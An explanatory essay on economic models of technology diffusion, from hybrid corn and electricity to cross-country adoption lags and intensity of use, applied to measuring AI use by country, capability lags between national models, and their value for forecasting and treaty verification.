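# Measuring how far AI has spread in each country, and whether the figures can serve forecasting and treaty verification

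## What the spread of a technology means and why anyone would measure it for AI

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or countries after its invention. Economists have studied it closely since the 1950s, first on farms and in factories and later across whole countries, and companies such as Microsoft now publish figures on the diffusion of AI in each country. Forecasters might want such figures to help them judge how far AI will spread and what will follow from it. Inspectors under a possible international agreement on AI might want them to help judge whether a state is doing what it promised. Whether the figures can help either group depends on what they measure, because "the spread of AI" can mean several different things.

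### From invention to effect

A technology can take decades after its invention to be used, to spread and to affect the economy. For example, Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that moving a magnet through a coil of wire generates a current, but Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station didn't start selling electricity to customers in lower Manhattan until 1882. Electricity then spread slowly and unevenly to other cities, to farms and to other countries. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) notes that Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949.

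Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saw rather little gain in output. The big gains in American manufacturing came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had put a separate motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work. The date of the first power station is therefore a poor guide to when the benefits came, and the date a chatbot first becomes available in a country should be treated with the same caution.

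### The S-shaped curve

The standard way of describing how a technology spreads comes from a study of corn. Griliches (1957) set out to explain why farmers in some American states had switched to hybrid seed years before farmers in others. The study, *Hybrid Corn*, was his doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, and he published an article from it in the journal *Econometrica* the same year. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing specially inbred lines of corn, and it yields roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary varieties.

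The early history of hybrid corn shows how long invention can take. G.H. Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to produce until Donald Jones found a way around the problem in 1918. The first sale of hybrid seed in Iowa was in 1924. Hybrids still covered only 6 percent of the state's corn land in 1935, but by 1940 they covered 90 percent.

Griliches summarised this sort of history, for 31 states and 132 smaller districts, with a logistic curve:

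P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the percentage of corn land under hybrid seed at time t, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The coefficient b is the speed. The constant a shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape, so for a given speed it sets the start. A logistic curve never reaches zero and so has no first day, so Griliches dated the "origin" of hybrid corn in each place from when the curve passed 10 percent.

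The curve is S-shaped because P grows at the rate bP(K − P)/K, which is proportional both to the level already reached and to the share of the ceiling still unfilled. Growth is slow at first because P is small, fastest when P is half of K, and slow again as P approaches K.

Iowa's two figures are enough for a rough estimate of the speed, b. The formula rearranges to ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt, which is a straight line in t. If the ceiling, K, is 100 percent, the left-hand side is −2.75 in 1935 and 2.20 in 1940. It rises by 4.95 in five years, so b is about 0.99 per year and the halfway point falls around the end of 1937. This is very fast. A speed of 1.00 means that hybrids went from 12 to 88 percent of the land in four years (Griliches 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, *Science*), compared with eight years at a speed of 0.5.

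Griliches reduced each district's history to a start date, a speed and a ceiling, then looked for what explained each. Start dates depended largely on seed companies, which went first to the places where they expected to sell the most seed. Breeders also had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each region, and good ones for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s. Farmers' reluctance therefore had little to do with why some parts of Alabama and Georgia passed the 10 percent mark only after 1948. Speed and the ceiling both depended on farmers. They switched faster where the extra profit was larger, and the ceiling was nearly 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt by 1959 but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

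Comin and Mestieri describe several competing explanations for why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. In "epidemic" models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so news spreads slowly while there are few users. "Probit" models assume instead that adopters differ in their costs or benefits, and that each one switches once the benefits exceed the costs. Both kinds of model can produce much the same curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for either.

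Griliches called the curve a "summary device", to be treated in the same spirit as an average. Looking back on this work later, he described time in the model as "essentially exogenous". In the formula, use rises with time, but nothing in it explains why.

The ceiling also cannot be estimated from the early part of a curve, which matters a good deal for AI. Griliches could estimate each ceiling because the process had nearly finished in many places. He did it by eye, trying different values of K until the plotted points fell on a straight line. While P is far below K, the formula is almost the same as P = Ke^(a + bt), in which K and a matter only through the product Ke^a, so a high ceiling with a late start gives almost the same figures as a low ceiling with an early start. For example, two curves can have the same speed and nearly identical beginnings, with one levelling off at 80 percent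 and the other at 40. When the first stands at 3.8 percent, the second stands at 3.6, a difference too small for any survey to detect reliably.

The ceiling can also change over time. Griliches noted in 1960 that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it, though a constant value fitted almost all areas well. But Comin and Mestieri report on a broader test of the logistic curve, which covered 3,921 pairings of a technology with a country and used measures of how heavily each country used the technology. The curve did not fit well in 53 percent of them, most often because the ceiling kept growing. AI developers release new versions every few months, each able to do things the last could not, so a fixed ceiling is a risky assumption for AI too.

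### Whether people use it, and how much

Those poor fits came from data that counted the amount of use, whereas the older studies had mostly counted adopters. Economists call the question of whether someone uses a technology at all the extensive margin, and the question of how much each user uses it the intensive margin. A firm in which one employee has the new software and a firm in which everybody has it are both adopters on the extensive margin. Comin and Mestieri give payment cards as an example of how the two fit together:

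card payments per person = share of people with a card × payments per cardholder

The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country use a chatbot and send it five requests a week each, while in another country 20 percent use one and send fifty each. The first country has three times the share of users but only three requests per inhabitant a week, compared with ten in the second.

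Both kinds of measure have drawbacks, which *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes in a note to its historical data on about 104 technologies in 161 countries. To calculate a share of adopters, a researcher must decide who counts as a potential adopter and find data on individual people or firms, which are scarce. Totals such as computers per head are easier to collect but harder to interpret, since they mix the number of users with the amount each one uses. Even with hybrid corn, it is easy to confuse how many farmers adopted with how much each one planted. Comin and Hobijn cite it as an example of measuring the fraction of farmers who had adopted, but the series Griliches fitted was the fraction of corn land planted with hybrid seed. Almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed at the first attempt, so the land figure also reflects how much of his land each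 farmer had switched.

The best-known figures on AI by country measure the extensive margin. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (software that produces text, images or code on request) during the quarter. Someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe in those three months counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

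### Building, hosting and using AI

A state's figure for corn described seed planted in that state, but AI is harder to assign to one place. A company can train a model, which means building it by a very large computation, in one country, then run it on chips in a second to answer someone in a third. A country's position in AI therefore has at least three parts: whether it can build frontier models (the most capable that exist at a given time), how many of the specialised chips needed to train and run models it hosts, and how much its people and firms use AI, whoever built it and wherever it runs. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) made much the same distinctions, introducing separate indices for the frontier, infrastructure and diffusion.

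A country can lead in developing AI without ranking near the top in its use. Microsoft estimates that the United Arab Emirates had the world's highest share of users in the first quarter of 2026, at 70.1 percent, while the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent. Yet the United States leads the world in both frontier models and infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). Both countries kept their ranks in the second quarter, when the U.S. share was 33.0 percent, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

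Building and hosting AI are also far more concentrated than using it. According to *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*, a Middle East AI News article on Microsoft's first diffusion report, the United States and China together have 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, and only seven countries have a model among the top 200. The seven include France, which also had the fifth-highest share of users in early 2026, but not the UAE. Building and use sometimes go together, but one cannot infer either from the other.

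A share is also a poor guide to the total number of users. The United States has more than twenty times as many working-age people as the UAE, so it has roughly ten times as many users even though its rate of use is less than half the UAE's.

### What a forecaster and an inspector want to know

Forecasting how many people and firms will use AI in 2030 requires estimating the speed and ceiling of a diffusion curve. AI's effects on output, wages and jobs depend more on the intensive margin, on which tasks people hand over, and on whether firms reorganise their work, as factory owners eventually did for electricity. Forecasters also want to predict the progress of AI itself. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems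 speed up AI research. Use might affect this progress because customers' payments help to fund the next models and AI developers are themselves heavy users of AI. Forecasters can tolerate a fair amount of error in the figures. If an estimate of the number of users is 10 percent too low every quarter, for example, the growth rate will still be right.

A treaty inspector asks the narrower question of whether a particular state is keeping a particular promise. The state might have promised to train no model with more than a set amount of compute (the quantity of computation), or to hold no more than a certain number of chips. Monitoring is collecting evidence about this, and verification is judging from that evidence whether the state has complied. The same 10 percent error could be serious here. If the limit is 100,000 chips and a state has 105,000, a count that is 10 percent too low gives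 94,500, and the state appears to comply. A state that is breaking its promise also has a reason to falsify the figures, a problem Griliches never had with Iowa's farmers. And the evidence has to concern the thing promised. Checking a limit on training requires knowing what a fairly small number of data centres are doing, rather than how many people in the country use a chatbot.

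## Adoption lag and intensity of use in past technologies

Generative AI is only a few years old, but economists have used the longer histories of steamships, telephones and tractors to estimate two numbers for each technology in each country. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and its first use in the country. The intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived, relative to income or population. Over the past two centuries, adoption lags in rich and poor countries have converged while intensities of use have diverged, so a country that got a technology early did not necessarily go on to use it much.

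### Two centuries of records

Most of the records come from Comin and Hobijn's Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which runs from 1800 to 2003 and has at most one figure a year for each series. Some series measure equipment, such as the tonnage of sailing ships. Others measure output, such as tons of steel from blast oxygen furnaces, or users, such as households with cable television. Coverage is uneven across sectors, with 44 of the 104 technologies in health care and two in tourism. Of the health series, 41 come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich.

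CHAT is a panel, meaning a table of many countries over many years. It is unbalanced because the series start and stop at different dates and many countries have no figures for many technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) selects 15 major technologies and 166 countries, but has more than ten annual observations for only 1,278 of the 2,490 possible technology-country pairs.

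Even the existing series need some care. Countries merge and break up, so Comin and Hobijn treat Russia and the Soviet Union as one country but Yugoslavia and its successors as separate ones. Definitions change too. Danish shipping figures left out ferries and fishing boats until 1831, and the compilers adjusted the earlier figures using that year's counts with and without them. Car registrations can include cars that no longer run. The series for sailing ships continues through their replacement by steamships, so anyone studying diffusion has to decide where to cut it off.

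One can use these data to compare countries without a model. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) measured how long ago the United States used each of ten technologies as intensively as another country does now. For example, according to the survey by Comin and Mestieri, Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a usage lag of 13 years. That lag could mean that computers reached Spain late, or that they arrived promptly and Spaniards bought fewer of them, and distinguishing between these explanations requires a model.

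### Moving one curve to the right and down

The logarithm of a country's electricity output, plotted against time, rises steeply at first and then more slowly. The curves that Comin and Mestieri show for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya look like copies of a single curve in different positions. A country's curve is further to the right if electricity arrived later, and lower if the country uses less of it at every stage, even long after arrival.

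Comin and Hobijn worked out how to estimate the shift to the right. Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, added an estimate of the shift down. The fullest version of the method is in Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, which a journal published in 2018. In plainer letters than theirs, the equation is

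u = c + h + y + gt + s[0.3 ln(t − v − D) − 0.7(y − n)] + error

Here u is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, y is the logarithm of GDP and n is the logarithm of population, so y − n is the logarithm of income per person. The technology was invented in year v and arrived after an adoption lag of D years, so t − v − D is the number of years since it arrived. The lag, D, and the height of the curve, h, are specific to each pairing of a technology with a country, whereas the trend, g, and the scaling factor, s, depend only on the technology.

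The remaining term, c, captures anything that raised or lowered the use of all technologies together in a given decade. It has one set of values for 17 "Western" countries (12 in Western Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand) and another for the rest of the world. The 0.7 is labour's share of income in the United States, and the 0.3 comes from published estimates of how far firms' prices exceed their costs.

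The equation includes y because a larger economy buys more of most things. Income per person has a minus sign because higher income means higher wages, which make goods produced with the technology more expensive. The equation uses the logarithm of the years since arrival because the model assumes that a technology improves through a steady stream of new versions, and that producers in each country use all the versions that have reached that country. Going from one version to two helps a great deal, but going from 50 to 51 hardly helps at all, so use grows quickly after arrival and then slows down.

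Comin and Mestieri fit the equation in two stages. They first estimate g and s for each technology using data from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest and probably the most accurate series. Then they hold those values fixed and estimate D and h for every country. The two stages involve about 2,500 parameters in total.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reaches country A in 1910 and country B in 1940. The two countries have the same income and population, but in the long run B will use half as much of the technology as A. The average estimate of s is about 4.57 for technologies measured by their output, and 0.3 times 4.57 is 1.37. Differentiating the logarithm of use shows that, apart from the trend the countries share, use in each grows at a yearly rate of 1.37 divided by the number of years since the technology arrived. In 1950, use grows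 by 3.4 percent a year in A, which has had the technology for 40 years, and by 13.7 percent in B, which has had it for ten.

An economist who knew only B's growth rate could divide 1.37 by 0.137, get ten years, and date the arrival to 1940. Light use in B doesn't affect this estimate, because halving every year's figure leaves the growth rate unchanged. Economists therefore estimate the lag from the curvature.

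Early comparisons of the level of use are misleading. B uses only 7 percent as much as A in 1950, 29 percent as much in 2000 and about 40 percent as much in 2100, although neither its lag nor its intensity has changed. The 30-year delay matters less over time, and eventually only the 50 percent difference in height remains. Economists therefore estimate intensity from the long-run height of the curve, after subtracting the effect of a late start.

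Although B uses half as much as A, its intensity is 86 percent of A's by Comin and Mestieri's measure. They divide the gap in height by s, because in their model a 1 percent rise in the intensity parameter raises the amount in use by about 4.6 percent. A further correction for the older versions that late adopters work with raises the figure to 95 percent.

An intensity of 47 percent would mean only about 3 percent as much use if income and lag were the same. In a poor country, lower wages offset some of this, so the actual gap in tractors or telephones can be quite different. The intensities below are therefore closer to measures of productivity than to counts of machines.

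Real series are much messier than this example. Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Their estimates for Argentina, Japan and Nigeria are 1868, 1901 and 1959. Each date is the year in which a curve of the standard shape would have to start to fit the country's figures, and it may not match the year the first steamship arrived. The curve explains 95 percent of the variation in the American series but only 14 percent in the Japanese one, because Japan lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War.

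### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 major technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 42 years and the average intensity was 47 percent of the Western level. Both varied enormously, as the averages for eight of the technologies show (with intensities converted from logarithms):

| Technology | Dated from | Average lag, years | Average intensity, % of Western level |
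|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Comin and Mestieri's introduction gives the 47 percent as the average for non-Western countries, but it seems to be the average for all countries. The 1,189 estimates behind it include 306 for Western countries, whose average is defined as 100 percent. Leaving those out gives an average of about 36 percent for non-Western countries.

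Adoption lags in Western and non-Western countries have converged. With each later year in which a technology appeared, the lag shortened by about 0.8 percent in Western countries and 1.1 percent elsewhere. On these trends, a technology from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one, while a technology from 1983 took about 11 and 14 years. The gap therefore shrank from 42 years to between three and four.

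The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. Outside the West, intensity relative to the Western level fell by 0.5 percent for each year later that a technology appeared. At that rate, it falls from 55 percent of the Western level for a technology from 1820 to about 24 percent for one from 1983.

I would trust the trend in lags more than the trend in intensity.

The invention date explains 41 percent of the variation in non-Western lags but only 11 percent of the variation in non-Western intensity. The figures in the table are high for spindles and the telegraph, low for the telephone and cars, and in between for the three newest technologies, so they don't look much like a steady decline. Comin and Mestieri considered a single drop around 1860 as an alternative and found that a straight line fits somewhat better.

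Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, report that countries converge by about 4 percent a year within a typical technology. This is compatible with diverging intensity, because countries can close much of the gap in each technology as it ages even if the final gap is wider for newer technologies than for older ones. In the worked example, B's use rose from 7 to 29 percent of A's in 50 years with no change in B's intensity.

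### What diffusion did to incomes

The published version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) puts the average adoption lag at 45 years and attributes at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in these lags. In their 2010 paper, Comin and Mestieri attributed 44 percent of the income differences to intensity of use. In later work, they studied how the income gap grew over time.

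Comin and Mestieri simulated two economies, the West and the rest of the world, that differ only in their estimated adoption lags and intensity of use. In both, the best available technology improves fast enough to raise incomes by 0.2 percent a year until 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine, and by 2 percent a year after that. The simulated income gap widened by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for the real gap. Differences in how technologies spread therefore account for about 75 percent of the increase.

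In the simulation, growth picked up around 1830 in the West and around 1870 elsewhere, and adoption lags produced about half of the income divergence before 1900. In the twentieth century, poorer countries benefited from shrinking lags, but less intensive use of technology held them back. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the relative incomes of the West and the rest of the world would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

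The 75 percent is an accounting result that leaves open why people in poorer countries used new technologies less, and whatever caused that may also have kept incomes down in other ways. Comin and Mestieri looked for an explanation in the technologies themselves, such as newer ones needing more capital, and found little. The quality of institutions doesn't obviously explain it, since by their account it has converged across countries over the same 200 years.

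### Newer estimates from WIPO

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). They found an average lag of 41 years and an average intensity of 53 percent of the level in advanced economies, both close to the earlier averages. The 53 percent again seems to include the advanced economies themselves, and one of the paper's regressions gives 44 percent for developing economies alone.

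According to their summary, lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those since 2000. Lags have surely fallen, but the 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Only two of the 31 technologies date from after 2000, and their average lags are seven years for 3G and two years for 4G. The average for all the technologies since 1950 is about 17 years.

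Mobile networks now reach poor countries quickly, but the recent convergence in measured intensity is weak evidence that people there use them as heavily as people in rich countries do. Fink and colleagues put developing economies at 110 percent of the advanced level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. They measure these three technologies by the number of people a network covers, whether or not those people use it. Coverage can't exceed the whole population, so once rich countries approach that limit, the others can only catch up. For mobile phones, where the data are numbers of users, the average intensity is just 43 percent.

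### How far to trust the estimates

The method assumes that the curve has the same shape in every country. If a country's telephone monopoly weakened gradually, use would keep growing quickly for longer than usual, and the country would look like a late adopter. Comin and Mestieri checked this assumption by letting s differ between countries. In 94 percent of cases, they could not reject the hypothesis that s was the same as in the baseline countries. Comin and Hobijn had obtained that result in only 69 percent of cases in an earlier test, which Comin and Mestieri report in their survey.

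Failing to reject a hypothesis is weak evidence when the series are short and noisy. The correlations between the freer version's estimates and the original ones are more reassuring, at 0.91 for lags and 0.80 for intensity. When Comin and Mestieri estimated the 0.3 in the equation from the data instead of fixing it in advance, the correlation for intensity fell to 0.57 overall, though it was typically 0.89 within a single technology. Lags still converged and intensity still diverged, and faster than before.

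Invention dates involve a good deal of judgement. The equation contains only the sum of the invention year and the lag, so moving the invention five years later makes every country's lag five years shorter. Comin and Mestieri dated synthetic fibres from 1924 in their survey and found an average lag of 38 years. In their later paper they used 1931 and found an average of 29 years. Differences between countries' lags are more reliable, because changing the invention date shifts every lag equally.

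Electric cars are a more extreme case. Fink and colleagues date them from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find an average adoption lag of 37 years. This puts their arrival in 2010, the first year of the data.

The adjustment for income may also bias the results. It assumes that use of a technology rises one for one with GDP, before the effect of wages. If people spend a growing share of their income on new technology as they get richer, some of what the method measures as low intensity of use will be the effect of poverty. Comin and Mestieri estimated the relationship from the long histories of the United States, Britain and France, and found that use rose by 1.58 to 1.99 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Using this steeper relationship changed the results only modestly. The estimated yearly decline in non-Western intensity went from 0.50 to 0.44 percent, and the share of the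 widening income gap that diffusion explains went from 75 to 67 percent. However, the check assumes that poor countries today respond to income as those three countries once did.

Part of the divergence in intensity could also be an artefact of a correction. Comin and Mestieri raise the measured intensity of late adopters to allow for their use of older versions of a technology, and this correction shrinks as adoption lags converge. Without it, intensity still declines by 0.37 percent a year, so the correction produces about a quarter of the trend.

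Missing data are harder to fix. Once a curve has straightened out, many arrival dates fit it about equally well, so the series has to include some of the early, curved part. Comin and Mestieri could use only 65 percent of their pairs of technologies and countries, and Fink and colleagues only 57 percent. For 2G, whose series starts nine years after the first network, 23 of 110 estimates were usable.

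Comin and Hobijn also had no usable estimates for some African countries where decolonisation or civil war had disrupted the usual pattern. They suspect that the missing data make poor countries' lags look too short, because the gaps are worst for old technologies, which spread most slowly. Some of the estimates that Comin and Mestieri kept are impossible as they stand. For a tenth of the countries in their results, the estimated adoption date for modern mail is at least five years before its invention, because the rules for keeping estimates allow some margin for error.

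Finally, the model gives each country a single lag for all versions of a technology. Under this assumption, a country that got its first tractor 20 years late will also get every newer model 20 years late. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that lags may change over time, but their data vary too little to measure the change. A fixed lag would be a bigger problem for AI, because a country could get the first chatbot late and the latest one on the day of its release. The method also has to take the shape of the curve from countries with long records, and even the United States has only about four years of records for generative AI.

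## The adoption lag of AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people in most countries could open it in a browser the same day. If that counts as arrival, the adoption lag of AI is zero almost everywhere, so comparing countries requires a stricter definition of arrival.

### Four possible dates of arrival

The loosest definition of arrival is the first use by anyone in the country. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, but by this definition it would have arrived there once a single student used it with a foreign phone number and software to disguise their location. Nobody recorded when that first use happened, and the date would mean little.

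Official availability is easier to look up, but the date can still be ambiguous. ChatGPT was available in Italy from the start, then went offline there for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority objected, so Italy arguably has two dates. The date also depends on the product. Anthropic opened its Claude chat app to Americans and Britons in July 2023 but to people in the European Union only in May 2024. The delay made very little difference to Europeans, because they already had GPT-4, which was about as capable as the best Claude model of that spring.

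A third possibility is the date when AI works in the local language. South Korea rose from 25th to 18th in Microsoft's ranking of AI use in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft (2026) attributes this partly to models getting better at Korean. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* also found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text to train on, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Language clearly affects use, but the date is hard to define. Malawians who read English didn't have to wait for AI to work in a local language. ChatGPT could answer in Korean from the beginning and gradually improved, so someone has to decide what quality is good enough to count.

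First use in production, meaning that a business relies on AI for its regular work, is the closest match to the historical data on steel and electricity. But it is harder to observe than a new power station, because official statistics don't record, for example, a translator in Nairobi who drafts with a chatbot. In most countries the first such use probably came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which again gives a lag of about zero.

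### The age of the best version in use

Economists define the adoption lag more strictly. In Comin and Hobijn's model, it is the age of the best version in use. Because the model assumes a fixed lag, this age equals the delay before the technology first reached the country, but for AI the two can differ greatly.

New versions of AI matter to users. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that use rose sharply after major product launches, such as DeepSeek's in early 2025, which came more than two years after chatbots arrived.

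A model's lag is better measured by how long ago the world's best model was only as good as this one. Counting from its release date would be misleading, because a company can release a model today that is no better than another company's model from last year. This measure is the usage lag of Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, applied to capability instead of the number of computers, and it needs a common scale of capability.

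### Turning capability into months

The research group Epoch AI publishes one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, k. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to corn, with capability in place of time. Fitting it to all the scores at once lets Epoch compare models evaluated on different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

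Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). A gap in points therefore converts to a lag:

lag in months = 12 × gap / 14

A country whose best available model is 5 points behind the frontier lags by 4.3 months, but this conversion depends on the pace of progress. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point gap would mean a lag of ten months.

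Epoch uses another method to compare the United States with China. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the most recent date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within 1 point of each other as equal. This method does not assume a steady trend. The table shows the results of both methods for four models on their release dates, using Epoch's data from September 2026.

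| Model | Released | ECI | Points behind the leader | Lag from the trend, months | Lag from the look-up, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (France) | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (OpenAI, U.S.) | 5 May 2026 | 143.6 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 13.1 |

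The two methods disagree most about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out one day after GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record by 3 points. If DeepSeek had released it two days earlier, the trend method would have given a lag of 8.0 months instead of 10.7. A jump at the frontier immediately lengthens every lag calculated from points, but it doesn't change the date when the frontier passed a given level.

The lag calculated by the look-up can also jump. On 30 March 2026, China was 7.7 months behind by this measure. The next day, Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored only about 1 point higher than the previous best Chinese model, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. The American record had barely risen between August and November 2025, so one extra point was enough to cut the lag by three months.

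The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which implies a lag of 2.4 to 6.6 months even if the leader's score is exactly right. And Epoch revises its scores as new results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. The two-point difference equals about seven weeks of lag. A lag quoted to the nearest tenth of a month is therefore far more precise than the evidence supports.

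### How far each country's own models trail

Microsoft's AI Frontier Index, from its November 2025 report, compares the best model built in each country with the best in the world. It covers the seven countries with a model in the top 200. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) lists the United States at the frontier, followed by China (5.3 months behind), South Korea (5.9), France (7.0), the United Kingdom (7.7), Canada (7.8) and Israel (11.6).

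The index measured these lags against GPT-5. China's entry was DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus and Israel's was AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7, according to CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report*. Terminus came out about six weeks after GPT-5, so China's 5.3-month lag must reflect a comparison of performance rather than release dates.

Choosing a country's best model involves some judgement too. In Epoch's data from early 2026, an Alibaba model from July 2025 scores almost 7 points above the original DeepSeek V3.1. Deciding which country a model belongs to can matter even more. Gemini 3 Pro took the record in November 2025, and Epoch lists its developer, Google DeepMind, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Britain was at the frontier if Google DeepMind counts as British, and well behind it otherwise.

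The most studied gap is between China and the United States. In data running to early 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and was four months at its narrowest. The same look-up applied to the September data gives a lag of between 4.4 and 7.7 months from late January to mid-August 2026.

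Other estimates for 2026 range from weeks to nine months:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a U.S. government evaluator, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports. It tested cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and found the model weaker than DeepSeek's own report suggested.
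- Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. It cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months, pointing to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one.

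Part of the disagreement comes from which American model Kimi K3 is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests in Moonshot's own published benchmarks. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old at the time, which makes the gap look very short, but it wasn't the best American model. Kimi K3 won only 12 of the 35 tests against Claude Fable 5, and on Epoch's scale OpenAI had passed Kimi K3's level in March.

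Percentages can mislead in the same direction. Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity based on a 2.7 percent performance gap in Stanford's AI Index. Converting a percentage gap into a lag requires knowing how quickly scores are rising. Kimi K3's 4.4-month lag, for example, is a difference of just 3 percent in ECI points.

For most countries, all these figures describe the companies and labs that build AI, not the people who use it. Israel's best model was nearly a year behind, but Israelis could use GPT-5 as soon as it came out. China is the main exception. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so the lag of China's own models is close to the lag of the models people there can officially use.

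### Unreleased, downloadable and everyday models

Estimates based on public releases miss models that laboratories have built but not released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it to customers in April 2025, and Epoch's comparison uses the April date. A correction would add to the estimated lag the time the leader holds its models back and subtract the time the follower does.

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a 2026 forum discussion, shows how much release delays could matter. The public gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was less than two months. One commenter points out that Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and puts the true gap at about six months. That estimate relies on a guess that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Outsiders rarely know when a model was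 finished, so they usually have to guess how much to correct the public gap. But if the leading laboratories hold models back for longer, the true gap is fairly clearly larger than the public one.

The gap between public models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that it averaged four months, or 8 points, over the first months of 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would correspond to nearly seven months. Epoch AI's figure is lower because the frontier was advancing unusually fast, with the record score rising by 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026.

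The gap also depends on the task. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

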